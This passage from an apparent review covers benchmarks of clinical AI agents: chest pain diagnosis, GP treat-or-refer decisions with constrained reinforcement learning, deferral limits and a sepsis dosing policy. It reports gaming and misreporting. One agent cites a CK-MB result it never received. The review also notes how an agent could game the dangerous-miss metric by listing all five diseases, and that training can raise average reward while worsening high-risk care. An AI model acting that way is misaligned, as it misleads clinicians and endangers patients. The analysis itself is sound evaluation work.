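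This rule greatly affects costs. Hulu-Med-30A3, a model adapted to medicine, spent an average of $1,131 per patient, although ordering every test in the record once would have cost $608. About 84% of its spending went on tests with no result in the record. Without those charges, its median cost would fall from about $420 to $120, and it would move from ninth-cheapest to third-cheapest of the ten models. An agent's costs in EDBench-CP therefore depend partly on how closely its orders match those of doctors in Boston.

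A first order for a test that has no result may be good medicine, but some of these orders are clearly malfunctions. Several models kept ordering the same test after being told that the result did not exist, until they ran out of steps. In the episodes where Hulu-Med-30A3 reached the step limit, two-thirds of its steps were repeat orders for a test that had no result, most often a CT angiogram.

### Grading and the dangerous-miss rate

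Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 grades each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the discharge diagnosis. It must first determine which of the patient's recorded problems caused the chest pain. An agent that gives this cause as its primary diagnosis scores 4 or 5, which counts as correct. It scores 3 if it lists the cause only as a secondary diagnosis or confuses two closely related forms of a disease. A wrong diagnosis scores 2 if it would lead to similar emergency care and 1 if it would lead to different care.

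To calibrate the grader, an emergency physician with 12 years' experience scored 400 diagnoses without seeing the AI's scores. Revising an earlier rubric and grader reduced their average excess strictness from 0.32 points to 0.03. Exact agreement with the physician rose from 34% to 50%, but disagreements of two points or more also rose, from 13.5% to 20.3%. The grader matched the physician's score on only nine of the 55 diagnoses that the physician scored 3. The researchers measured the improvement on the same 400 diagnoses they had used to revise the rubric, all from one model, so agreement on other models' answers may be worse.

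The dangerous-miss rate covers patients whose main diagnosis was a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism, an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or cardiac tamponade (fluid pressing on the heart):

dangerous-miss rate = time-critical patients whose diagnosis scored 1 or 2 / all time-critical patients

The dangerous-miss rate depends less on the grader than accuracy does. For the 400 calibration diagnoses, accuracy was 58.5% by the physician's scores, 46.0% by the first grader's and 54.8% by the revised grader's. The dangerous-miss rate ranged only from 27.3% to 29.5%, because graders rarely disagree about a completely wrong answer.

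False alarms don't affect this rate, though. Since a correct secondary diagnosis scores 3, an agent could avoid most dangerous misses by listing all five diseases for every patient. An agent trained only to lower the rate would probably learn to do this.

### Results for ten models

Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 of the visits. They chose a mix of diagnoses in which 139 patients, or 35%, had a time-critical disease, compared with 16% in the full collection. Of those 139 patients, 88 had a heart attack and 40 a pulmonary embolism. Only seven had an aortic dissection and four a pneumothorax, so the dangerous-miss rate provides little evidence about those two diseases.

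| Model | Mean score | Median cost | Dangerous-miss rate | Requests with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 30.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 24.5% | 20.9% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | $420 | 25.9% | 60.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.03 | $332 | 34.5% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | $341 | 35.3% | 27.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | $328 | 39.6% | 17.8% |
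| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | $425 | 37.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | $419 | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | $389 | 36.0% | 44.6% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | $326 | 45.3% | 33.2% |

Qwen3.8-27B had the highest score, was right about half the time, and was by far the cheapest. But it missed 42 of the 139 time-critical patients, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed 34. A hospital choosing by safety might therefore pick Qwen3.6-35B-A3B despite its lower score and higher price.

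A difference of eight patients could easily be chance. The second model spent about $240 more per patient on average, so if the difference is real, each dangerous miss avoided cost roughly $12,000 in this sample. In the full collection, where time-critical diseases are about half as common, the figure would be nearer $26,000. A hospital would probably accept that price to catch a heart attack, although the estimate leaves out the harm from extra scans.

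Most of the agents hardly adapted their spending to the patient. Whatever the disease, their median bills clustered around $341, the price of one ECG, one blood draw and one CT angiogram. This routine works well for pulmonary embolism, which the angiogram can confirm or rule out, but much less well for coronary disease. Across all ten models, 75% of pulmonary embolism diagnoses were correct, compared with 42% of coronary disease diagnoses.

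The agents had the ECG machine's written report, but they were correct for only 45% of patients even with STEMI, the type of heart attack that an ECG is most expected to reveal. Wu and colleagues also gave the tracing itself to the nine models that can read images, but their accuracy on these patients stayed at 45%.

### Choosing evidence and interpreting it

An agent can fail because it orders the wrong tests or because it misreads the right ones. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues ran each model on the same patients under two further conditions. In one, the model saw only the information available on arrival and had to answer at once. In the other, it received every recorded result together. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved when it chose for itself:

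share of the gain = (own choices − no evidence) / (all evidence − no evidence)

An agent that scored 2.5 with no evidence, 3.5 with all the evidence and 3.1 with the evidence it chose would have achieved 60% of the possible gain. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74%. Gemma-4-31B achieved only 27%, even though it spent almost as much as the full set of tests would have cost. Gemma was about as good as the best models when given all the evidence, so its main weakness was choosing which tests to order.

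All ten models scored about the same with no evidence, and the differences between them roughly doubled when they had all of it, so they differ more in how they interpret results than in what they can guess from the history. Interpretation also accounts for many of the failures, since in 45% of the episodes that scored 1 or 2, the same model still scored 1 or 2 when it had the whole record.

The all-evidence score is an imperfect upper bound because the model could write only two sentences of reasoning before answering, whereas an agent working step by step could reason about every result. The full record also shows which tests the doctors ordered, so a model can infer what they suspected.

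Training may close much of the accuracy gap between agents that must choose their tests and models given the complete case. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), an agent trained to choose its tests reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for an agent that relied on prompting alone and 94.2% for a model fine-tuned on complete cases and given all the information at once.

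### Stopping after one troponin

When the agents missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of the three troponin results in the record. Troponin takes hours to rise after the heart muscle is damaged, so an early sample can be normal during a heart attack. In people with kidney failure, troponin can be high all the time. In both situations, doctors repeat the test to see whether the value is changing.

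An early troponin test errs predictably because the sample was taken too soon. A later sample corrects that error, so repeating the test after a negative result can be worth much more than its $45. This differs from the invented case of treating or testing, where a repeat after a negative result was worth almost nothing because the two runs made random, independent errors.

Qwen3.8-27B stopped too early with a 60-year-old woman on dialysis whose troponin was 39 times the upper limit. The agent noted that kidney failure could explain the result and that it needed to see whether the value was rising, but it ordered a chest X-ray and never repeated the troponin. It later cited a normal result for CK-MB, another marker of heart damage, although the blood tests had not included CK-MB. After five steps and $93, it diagnosed pain unrelated to the heart. The woman had had a heart attack, which the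 same model identified when given the whole record at once.

The instructions may have contributed to this mistake. They included a preference for cheap tests and a warning against diagnosing a heart attack from a mildly abnormal troponin in kidney failure, although a troponin 39 times the limit is more than mildly abnormal.

Agents also wrongly took a normal troponin to rule out all heart disease, so they missed unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but its muscle is not yet dying. After ruling out heart disease, they often failed to order the CT angiogram that would have revealed a blood clot in the lungs or a torn aorta. For patients with a pulmonary embolism, agents were right in 84% of the episodes in which they ordered the angiogram and 44% of those in which they did not.

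A single early result can change which tests an agent orders. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B worked through the case of a 62-year-old man with an aortic dissection twice, once with the ECG tracing and once with only the machine's report, which suggested a possible old heart attack. With the tracing, it rejected that suggestion and ordered a CT angiogram to look for a clot in the lungs. The scan showed the torn aorta, but this depended on luck, since the agent had not ordered any test to look for a dissection. With the report alone, it ordered two troponins and no angiogram, then diagnosed probable muscle pain.

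### Four physicians in Hangzhou

Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, worked through the same visits in the same environment. Wu and colleagues discarded submissions with fewer than two actions or less than 30 seconds of work, which left 307. The physicians averaged a score of 2.70, missed 33.6% of the time-critical patients and spent a median of $613. On the same 307 patients, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.41, missed 24.8% and spent $105. The physicians and the model both had access to the ECG tracings.

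Translation weakens the comparison between the physicians and the agent. The physicians read machine-translated American cases and wrote short diagnoses in Chinese, in the style of their own hospital. A language model was better placed to produce the kind of list that an American discharge summary contains. In a check of 25 of the physicians' diagnoses, translating them into English before grading raised the average score by 0.24 points, about a third of the gap between the physicians and the agent. The check could not measure how much meaning the physicians had lost when reading the translated cases.

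Each physician also saw different patients, so it is unclear how much of the range in their dangerous-miss rates, from 25.6% to 50.0%, reflects skill and how much reflects the mix of cases. The discarded submissions further complicate the comparison because 55 of the 70 came from one person. Each physician saw so few patients that the ranking of physicians and models can reverse. One physician missed six of 23 time-critical patients, while Qwen3.8-27B missed ten of the same 23.

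The difference in cost partly reflects local practice. The physicians ordered imaging for 93% of patients, and the agent ordered it for 66%. Scans are relatively cheap and quick in Chinese emergency departments, but EDBench-CP uses American prices to calculate their cost.

### A patient who does not change

The clock in EDBench-CP advances by a fixed amount for each type of test, although in a real department the same blood test may take far longer on a busy night. The clock does not affect the score, so an agent that finds a torn aorta after several hours scores as well as one that finds it in 20 minutes. The patient does not deteriorate in the meantime. The agent cannot give treatment, and a replayed record could not show the effect of a treatment the real patient never received.

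This matters most for repeated tests. Wu and colleagues included laboratory results from up to 12 hours after the patient left the emergency department, which raised the share of patients with a second troponin result from 21.5% to 74%. An agent can therefore order troponin twice in a row and receive a value from many hours later, without having to decide whether the patient can safely wait for it.

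Some of the missing second troponins may come from confusion about the environment rather than poor medical judgment. The physicians' instructions explained that repeating an order would bring the next result, while the agents' instructions mentioned only that the choice of blood panel affected which sample they received. Agents that tried to wait got an error message. In 211 of the 4,000 episodes, agents requested something the environment could not do, most often a step in managing the patient, such as waiting for a repeat measurement, calling a specialist or starting treatment.

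Results can also arrive out of order. When Qwen3.8-27B requested an examination of the woman on dialysis, it received findings from her admission to the hospital, when she was already sedated and on a ventilator. The agent had to reconcile these with its earlier information, which described a patient who had just arrived with mild pain.

### Missing patients and stronger models

EDBench-CP includes only patients whom the hospital admitted, so it leaves out what is often the hardest decision about chest pain, whether someone can safely go home. It also omits patients with heart attacks whom doctors wrongly sent home.

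Wu and colleagues ran all ten agents on their own computers and tested no leading proprietary model, so the 24.5% miss rate is not the best current AI can do. In 2024, privacy rules kept Hager and colleagues from sending MIMIC records to companies such as OpenAI and Google. Schwethelm and colleagues have since used Google's Gemini under terms that forbid the company from keeping the data.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later result. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed 91.7% of 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, including 86.2% of heart attacks and 84.0% of pulmonary embolisms. These figures suggest stronger models miss fewer dangerous diseases, but they are not comparable with EDBench-CP's because all the patients had one of 12 preselected diseases. Only 13 had a heart attack and 15 a pulmonary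 embolism.

Bao and colleagues also built an agent, Decision2Care, whose stopping decisions are easier to inspect. At each step, it gives a probability for every available action, including ending the search, and takes the most probable one. It orders a specific blood test if it estimates at least a 50% probability that the test is needed now. A reviewer can read these numbers, remove a result and run the case again to see what changes. In one patient, the probability of a pulmonary embolism rose from 45% after an abdominal scan to 96% after a chest scan.

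The 50% rule is simpler than Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds, which depend on the benefit of treatment and the harm of testing. A test for a torn aorta may be worth ordering even when the chance of finding one is far below half, so the model needs to take that danger into account when it judges whether a test is needed. Decision2Care was right about 86.5% of all admissions and took about two seconds per patient, but it recognized only 69.2% of heart attacks.

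## Treat or refer: decisions in general practice

A general practitioner (GP) can refer a patient to a specialist after failing to work out what is wrong or finding something too dangerous to handle in a small clinic. The agents in the chest pain study could not refer patients, because every episode had to end in a diagnosis. In GPAgentBench-2K, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, the agent can end an episode either by diagnosing the patient and starting treatment or by referring the patient without giving a diagnosis.

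The agent can end a case wrongly in two ways. A missed referral is an error of omission, in which the agent manages a patient locally who should have gone to a specialist. In an unnecessary referral, it sends a specialist a patient whom a GP could safely have treated. An agent could avoid all missed referrals by referring every patient, or all unnecessary ones by referring none, so neither rate is very informative on its own.

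### The simulated visit

The cases come from records of real visits in a primary-care network. Two senior physicians, with 35 and 41 years of experience, checked them. For patients the GP treated, they judged whether the evidence supported the diagnosis, whether GPs commonly manage the condition, and whether the treatment was safe. For referred patients, they judged whether the findings made referral strictly necessary and whether the destination was right. The collection includes only the 2,428 cases that both physicians passed on every point.

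An episode starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The complaint includes 2.2 symptoms on average and the full record 4.9, so the agent has to ask for the rest. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, plays the patient. The patient may be impatient, overanxious, long-winded, distrustful, neutral, or so eager to please that they understate their symptoms. Patients also differ in how well they speak English, how much they remember and how confused they are.

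Clinical experts wrote a rule, known as an action mask, that limits what the agent may do at each stage. At first it may ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose or refer, but not treat. A referral ends the visit. After a diagnosis, the agent may only treat, which also ends the visit. The agent fails if it has neither referred nor treated the patient after ten turns.

The mask sensibly stops agents from treating before they diagnose, but it also removes the option to refer once they have made a diagnosis. A GP who suspects rectal cancer would normally say so and then refer the patient. In GPAgentBench-2K, an agent that names the cancer can no longer refer. Even if its treatment plan sends the patient to a surgeon, the scoring program counts the visit as a missed referral because it checks only the final action. The instructions do tell agents that treatment must follow a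 diagnosis. Chen and colleagues do not report how many missed referrals arose this way.

In one published case, a patient reports blood in the stool, and the examination reveals an irregular mass in the rectum. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, orders another test, diagnoses rectal cancer and treats the patient locally. The diagnosis may well be right, but the model should have referred the patient. After training, the same model makes an urgent referral once the examination reveals the mass.

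The instructions also list the examinations and tests that have results in the patient's record, and any other request comes back as unavailable. The agent therefore doesn't have to order tests without knowing whether results exist, which was a major problem in the chest pain study. However, the list also gives the agent clues about what the GP suspected.

### Why a fixed penalty fails

Chen and colleagues define the agent's task as a constrained Markov decision process:

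maximize J_R(π) subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ ε_k for every cost k

J_R(π) is the expected total reward per episode under policy π. J_Ck(π) is the expected total of cost k, and ε_k is the limit on that cost. The reward comes from correct diagnoses and treatments. The first cost is a safety cost, which is 1 if the visit has the wrong ending and 0 otherwise. The second is the price of the tests, with a limit of $100 per visit.

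Because the limits apply to averages, a policy could keep missed referrals below 5% of all patients and still miss every patient with a particular rare cancer.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe act. Suppose that a patient needs a referral and the agent knows it. Treating the patient earns 10 for the right diagnosis, minus a penalty of 2, for a total of 8. Referring earns 5. The agent will treat every such patient unless the penalty exceeds 5. Better diagnostic skill strengthens this incentive, because the agent earns the 10 more reliably.

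The agent is usually unsure whether a patient needs a referral. Let q be the probability that the patient does, and c the penalty for treating a patient who needed one. If treatment still earns 10 before any penalty, its average value is 10 − cq, so referring, which earns 5, is better when q is above 5/c. This works like the treatment threshold for a single disease. With a penalty of 6, the agent refers only patients who are at least 83% likely to need it. The threshold falls to 25% with a penalty of 20 and to 5% with a penalty of 100. The designer wants to limit the share of patients missed but can only set c. The resulting share also depends on how well the agent estimates q, which changes throughout training.

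Sometimes no fixed penalty will lead the agent to the best policy. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients need a referral and the agent cannot tell which. It treats everyone if the penalty is below 12.5 and refers everyone if it is higher. If the limit allows 20 missed patients per 100, the best policy is to refer half the patients at random. At exactly 12.5, the agent has no reason to prefer that policy to any other.

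Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in a small mathematical problem, where every penalty gives a solution that either violates the limit or overshoots it and performs worse than necessary. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. Of those six, the one closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy. A method that adjusted the penalty during training hit the 70% target and reached 84% accuracy.

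### A penalty that adjusts itself

The adjustable penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training alternates between two steps. The agent first improves its policy for the current penalties, by increasing

J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_Ck(π) − ε_k)

and the training program then updates each penalty:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(Ĉ_k − ε_k))

Ĉ_k is the cost measured in the latest batch of episodes, and η sets the step size. The penalty rises while this cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

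In the example with rewards of 10 and 5, suppose the agent may miss at most 5% of the patients who need a referral, and η is 2. The penalty starts at zero, so the agent treats all these patients and misses 100% of them. Each update then adds 2 × (1 − 0.05) = 1.9. After three updates the penalty is 5.7, and the agent begins to refer everyone who needs it. Because it now misses nobody, the penalty falls by 0.1 per update. When the penalty reaches 4.9, the agent goes back to treating everyone, and the next update raises the penalty to 6.8. From then on, the agent misses every referral in about one round out of 20.

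Averaged over training, the agent meets the 5% limit exactly. But a hospital installs only one version of the agent, and in this example that version misses either all the referrals or none. Real training changes the agent gradually, so it usually swings less between these extremes. But Ramirez and colleagues warn that such training can oscillate or diverge, and that an agent may meet a limit on its training cases and exceed it on new ones.

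*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that the method converges under "Slater-type regularity", which roughly means that some policy must stay strictly inside every limit. Chen and colleagues set their safety limit at zero wrong endings, so no policy can stay strictly inside it. As long as the agent makes any mistakes, the safety multiplier can only rise. They capped it at 6 to keep training stable, and once it reaches that cap it is a fixed penalty again. They say that their method gives no formal guarantee.

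The rewards add to the problem. A correct diagnosis earns 5 points and a correct treatment 3, while a referral only avoids the safety penalty. In raw points, an agent that correctly diagnoses and treats a patient who needed a referral would get 8 − 6 = 2, which is more than the 0 it would get for referring. The training method rescales rewards and costs, so the agent doesn't learn from these exact sums, but they show how low the penalty cap is.

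That method is Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization (C-GRPO), from the 2026 paper of the same name by Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues. The model works through the same case several times, and training makes the runs that scored above the group's average more likely. C-GRPO rescales the reward and each cost separately before combining them. If it combined them first, raising the penalty for one cost would also change the weight of all the others.

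C-GRPO did not always meet its limits in its developers' own experiments either. In a driving simulation, one limit required the car to stay on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. Training raised the share from 78.9% to 92.8% in real scenes and from 75.6% to 83.0% in synthetic ones.

### Overconfident and overcautious agents

Chen and colleagues tested 16 existing models on 485 cases, 201 of which needed a referral. Diagnostic accuracy fell each time they added an action, by up to 21 percentage points in total. Treatment scores fell most, by 2.9 points on average, when referral became an option.

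| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Correct endings | Tests per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% | 55.9% | $253 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% | 55.9% | $231 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% | 56.3% | $147 |
| Huatuo-o1 72B (medical) | 62.3% | 39.3% | 60.2% | 48.5% | $325 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% | 60.2% | $218 |
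| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% | 41.2% | $34 |
| Always treat | – | 100% | 0% | 58.6% | – |
| Always refer | – | 0% | 100% | 41.4% | $0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic results but failed to refer 135 of the 201 patients who needed a specialist. Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were overconfident, keeping most patients in the clinic whether or not they needed a referral. Kimi K2.6 and Huatuo-o1 were overcautious, missing fewer referrals but failing to manage most of the patients they could have treated.

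Readers can calculate the last two rows from the patient counts. Since 284 of the 485 patients did not need a referral, an agent that never refers anyone chooses the right ending for 58.6% of all patients. Of the models in the table, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, and its lead of 1.6 points is smaller than the standard error of its score, 2.2 points. None of five further models in the appendix scored above 58.6%.

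The results suggest that the models struggle to tell which patients need a referral, so instructing them to refer more readily would not be enough to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 referred 33% of the patients who needed it and 28% of those who did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest gap of all the models, 52% against 42%. With gaps this narrow, lowering the threshold for referral would add almost as many unnecessary referrals as correct ones. *Dental-TriageBench* (2026) found a similar problem in models that sort dental patients by specialty. Human raters referred slightly too often and missed little, while the models missed much more without making correspondingly fewer unnecessary referrals.

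How bad these results are depends on how much worse a missed referral is than an unnecessary one. The safety cost weights them equally, so missing a cancer counts the same as sending someone with a tension headache to a neurologist. If a missed referral is instead w times as bad as an unnecessary one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96 missed and 118 unnecessary referrals give a total harm of 96w + 118. Never referring anyone gives 201w, and referring everyone gives 284. Gemini beats both only if w is between about 1.1 and 1.7. Most doctors would probably put w far higher, which would make referring everyone the best policy in this comparison, although no health service could afford it.

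Some of the errors may be unfinished visits rather than wrong decisions. DoctorAgent-RL, which was trained only to ask questions and diagnose, missed 89.1% of the needed referrals and got 81.0% of the manageable patients wrong. Since it rarely referred patients who needed it, it is unlikely to have referred four-fifths of those who didn't. It used 9.4 of its ten turns on average, often repeating questions, so visits that ran out of turns probably count as errors in both groups. Kimi K2.6 averaged 8.7 turns, so part of its 71.8% may also come from unfinished visits.

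The diagnosis scores also call for caution because they seem to leave out the patients an agent referred. Their standard errors mostly fit such a calculation, which would mean that Claude Opus 4.7's score covers about 340 patients and Kimi K2.6's about 160. An agent could raise such a score by referring every patient it found hard to diagnose.

### Training a small model

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B in the environment, once with ordinary GRPO, which folds everything into a single reward, and once with C-GRPO.

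| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals (of 201) | Unnecessary referrals (of 284) | Tests per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 180 (89.6%) | 60 (21.1%) | $445 |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 168 (83.6%) | 81 (28.5%) | $438 |
| C-GRPO | 52.2% | 165 (82.1%) | 74 (26.1%) | $435 |

The constraints prevented only three more missed referrals than ordinary training did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in diagnosis was larger.

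The two kinds of error add up to 240 wrong endings before training and 239 after C-GRPO. Training removed about 15 missed referrals and added about 14 unnecessary ones. That is an improvement if missed referrals are worse, but the safety cost that the method was meant to reduce barely changed. The published management accuracy rises from 47.4% to 51.0%, but the untrained model's error rates imply a starting accuracy of 50.5%, so the 47.4% figure may be a mistake.

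The agent chose the wrong ending for about half of the patients, when the limit was zero, and spent $435 per visit on tests, when the limit was $100.

One likely reason is that the untrained model almost never referred the patients who needed it. GRPO trains a model by comparing several runs of the same case. If none of the runs ends in a referral, they all have the same safety cost, and the comparison provides no information about referring. If every patient who needs a referral had a 10.4% chance of getting one in each run, 42% of eight-run groups would contain no referral. The real share is probably higher, because a model tends to handle the same patient the same way each time. Showing the model examples of good referrals before GRPO would be a sensible first step.

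Higher average reward can also hide worse care for the patients at greatest risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on three simulated tasks simple enough that the best possible policy could be calculated. One task was assessing chest or abdominal pain. The agent received a small penalty for each question and its main reward for the final decision.

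Training on that reward often raised average performance but taught the agent to decide after a single question or to fail in rare emergencies. Murphy and Saenz added extra reward during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the pain task, this improved results in three separate training runs and avoided the collapse in performance on high-risk patients that outcome-only training produced. But the test set contained only two such patients, so the evidence for safety is weak.

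Another experiment started with a model that had already learned careful questioning from examples. Further training raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but it then performed worse on high-risk patients. Good examples alone may not be enough, because later training can undo what the model learned from them.

### Whose referrals are correct?

The correct final decision in GPAgentBench-2K depends partly on local practice, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their referral norms are specific to the institution. In one sample record, a woman has visible blood in her urine, worsening urinary symptoms and a slightly raised white cell count, but her temperature and blood pressure are normal. Her GP sent her to the emergency department the same day, and the hospital admitted her. A GP elsewhere might have treated an infection first and booked a urology appointment, which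 GPAgentBench-2K would count as a missed referral.

The two physicians' review removes the most doubtful cases, but two people cannot represent practice in every health system. No GPs worked through the cases under the same conditions as the agents, so it is unknown how often a competent doctor would disagree with the reference. If GPs from another country also missed 40% of the referrals, the agents' missed referrals would be weaker evidence of poor judgment.

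The agents did not receive the network's referral criteria. They were told to refer when care in the clinic would be "unsafe or insufficient" and to be both cost-conscious and safety-first. Clearer criteria might help a great deal. *CPGPrompt* (2026) turned three clinical guidelines into explicit steps for a language model, which then missed no case that needed a referral. It was worse at choosing among several referral pathways, especially for headaches. The test cases required the model to apply a known guideline, which is easier than recognizing danger in an open-ended visit.

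Referral rates can also depend on non-medical details of the prompt. *Please Reach Out* (2026) examined chatbots' responses to people who disclosed mental health symptoms. Telling the model to play a persona cut referrals to professional help by more than half, even for the most severe symptoms. Chen and colleagues used only one prompt, which cast the model as a GP, so their figures may not hold under other prompts.

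The ten-turn limit probably increases both missed and unnecessary referrals. Every question, examination, test, diagnosis and treatment uses a turn, so a thorough agent may have to decide whether to treat or refer before it has found the decisive fact. GPs also have limited time, but unlike the agents they can ask a patient to come back next week, which is often the best way to tell a passing illness from a serious one.

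The simulated patient is another weak point. The two physicians reviewed 32 conversations and found that 96.9% of the patient's replies fitted the record and that the assigned personality came through in 87.5% of the ratings. But if 3% of replies contain something false or unsupported, a five-question visit has about a one in seven chance of including at least one such reply. A small model playing a confused patient may also be confusing in ways that real patients are not.

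Finally, 41% of the test patients needed a referral, and the share is probably much lower in an ordinary clinic. Even the 41% is uncertain, because the appendix gives 55% for the whole dataset, and the test cases were supposed to have the same mix. When fewer patients need a referral, a model with the same error rates makes more unnecessary ones. If 50 of every 1,000 patients needed a specialist, Gemini 3.1 Pro would, at its measured rates, refer 26 of them and 394 of the other 950.

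### Testing a limit after training

An agent that refers a patient is abstaining, which means it passes the case to someone else instead of deciding. Abstaining makes it possible to check a safety limit directly rather than rely on training to enforce it. *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) takes this approach with a diagnostic agent that can stop and give its diagnosis, continue with another test, or defer to a clinician.

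A separate program estimates the risk that the current diagnosis is wrong. The agent stops testing when that risk falls below a threshold, and defers if the risk is still too high after a set number of tests. Wu and Rus require that at most 25% of the agent's diagnoses be wrong and that it give a diagnosis for at least 70% of patients. Without the second requirement, an agent could meet the first by deferring nearly every patient.

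The study tested the agent on 367 emergency patients with abdominal pain. When the agent decided for itself when to stop, it diagnosed every patient and was wrong about 30.8% of them. With the option to defer, it ordered fewer than half as many tests, diagnosed 78.8% of the patients, and was wrong about 16.9% of those it diagnosed. The agent's error rate was 28.3% with the history alone and 34.3% after every available test, so more testing would not have been a substitute for deferring.

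To get a statistical guarantee, developers must freeze the complete policy and then test it on patients whose diagnoses played no part in its design. If the agent diagnoses 289 new patients and makes no more than about 59 errors, a true error rate above 25% can be rejected at the usual 5% significance level. This guarantee holds however the agent works and even if its risk estimates are inaccurate, but it applies to future patients only if they resemble those in the test.

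Wu and Rus do not yet have such a guarantee, because they had already seen the diagnoses of their test patients while developing the method. When they divided their development patients in 20 ways, the policy met both requirements in only six. The limit also applies to the average across patients, so the agent could still do badly with a particular group.

The same test would suit a GP agent, with separate limits on missed and unnecessary referrals. Wu and Rus count every deferral as safe and assign it a fixed penalty. In general practice a referral can be a mistake, so the designers would need reliable labels for both treatment and referral, and the doubts about local norms would remain.

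### Newer models in online consultations

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the successors to the leading models from the GPAgentBench-2K tests in simulated online consultations in November 2026. The agent talks to a simulated patient who raises their own worries, and it can record prescriptions, referrals and follow-up plans. It can both diagnose and refer the same patient, which removes the most artificial feature of GPAgentBench-2K.

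GPT-6 Astra passed 86% of the triage and referral cases, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% and Gemini 4 Argon passed 81%. All the models tested scored between 74% and 93%. These scores are much higher than those from GPAgentBench-2K, but the newer models are only one possible reason. An AI grader accepts any reasonable plan, considering the destination and urgency as well as the need for referral. The published scores do not separate missed referrals from unnecessary ones.

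The mix of patients may also raise referral scores. Of the 579 public cases, 250 come from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series that Microsoft used. Most of those patients were probably ill enough to need care in person, so an agent that refers almost everyone could score well. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash had the highest referral score, 93%, but it also made at least one misleading or potentially harmful medical statement in 54% of its conversations.

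Prescribing was harder for these agents than referring. GPT-6 Astra's medication plans passed in 43% of cases, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon passed in 50%. Zhu and colleagues also counted how often an agent got every applicable part of the care plan right, from diagnosis to follow-up. No model did so in more than 43.2% of cases.

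## Treatment over a hospital stay: the AI Clinician and ClinEnv

If an agent recommends less fluid than a patient's doctors gave, the record doesn't show how the patient would have done on the agent's recommendation. Anyone who uses old records to assess an agent's treatment decisions has to deal with this missing information.

The developers of the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, estimated how patients would have fared under its recommendations from the outcomes of other patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment. *ClinEnv* checks whether an agent makes the same choices as the patient's own doctors, and doesn't consider outcomes. Estimating outcomes depends on strong assumptions, and comparing decisions with the record needs fewer, but only the estimates could reveal a policy better than current practice.

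### Learning doses from sepsis records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. When fluids alone no longer maintain the pressure, the patient is in septic shock. More than 40% of patients in septic shock die in the hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still in dispute, so doctors treat similar patients very differently, and a learning program can compare those treatments.

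*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used data from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers represented up to 72 hours of each stay as four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory values. They then clustered these descriptions into 750 groups, which became the states of a Markov decision process.

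The agent chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations. The lowest level of each is no dose, and the other four divide the nonzero doses that doctors gave into quarters, from smallest to largest. The agent receives a reward only at the end, which is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The developers counted how often each dose in each state led to each following state. The value of dose a in state s is then

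Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s′) is the value of the next state s′ under the current policy, and γ, set at 0.99, makes a reward worth 1% less for each step of delay. The program starts with an arbitrary dose for each state, calculates the values of these doses, switches every state to its best dose, and repeats the last two steps until the doses stop changing. The developers left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the agent would not recommend treatments doctors had rarely tried.

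The resulting policy gives less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors do. In records from 128 other US hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%.

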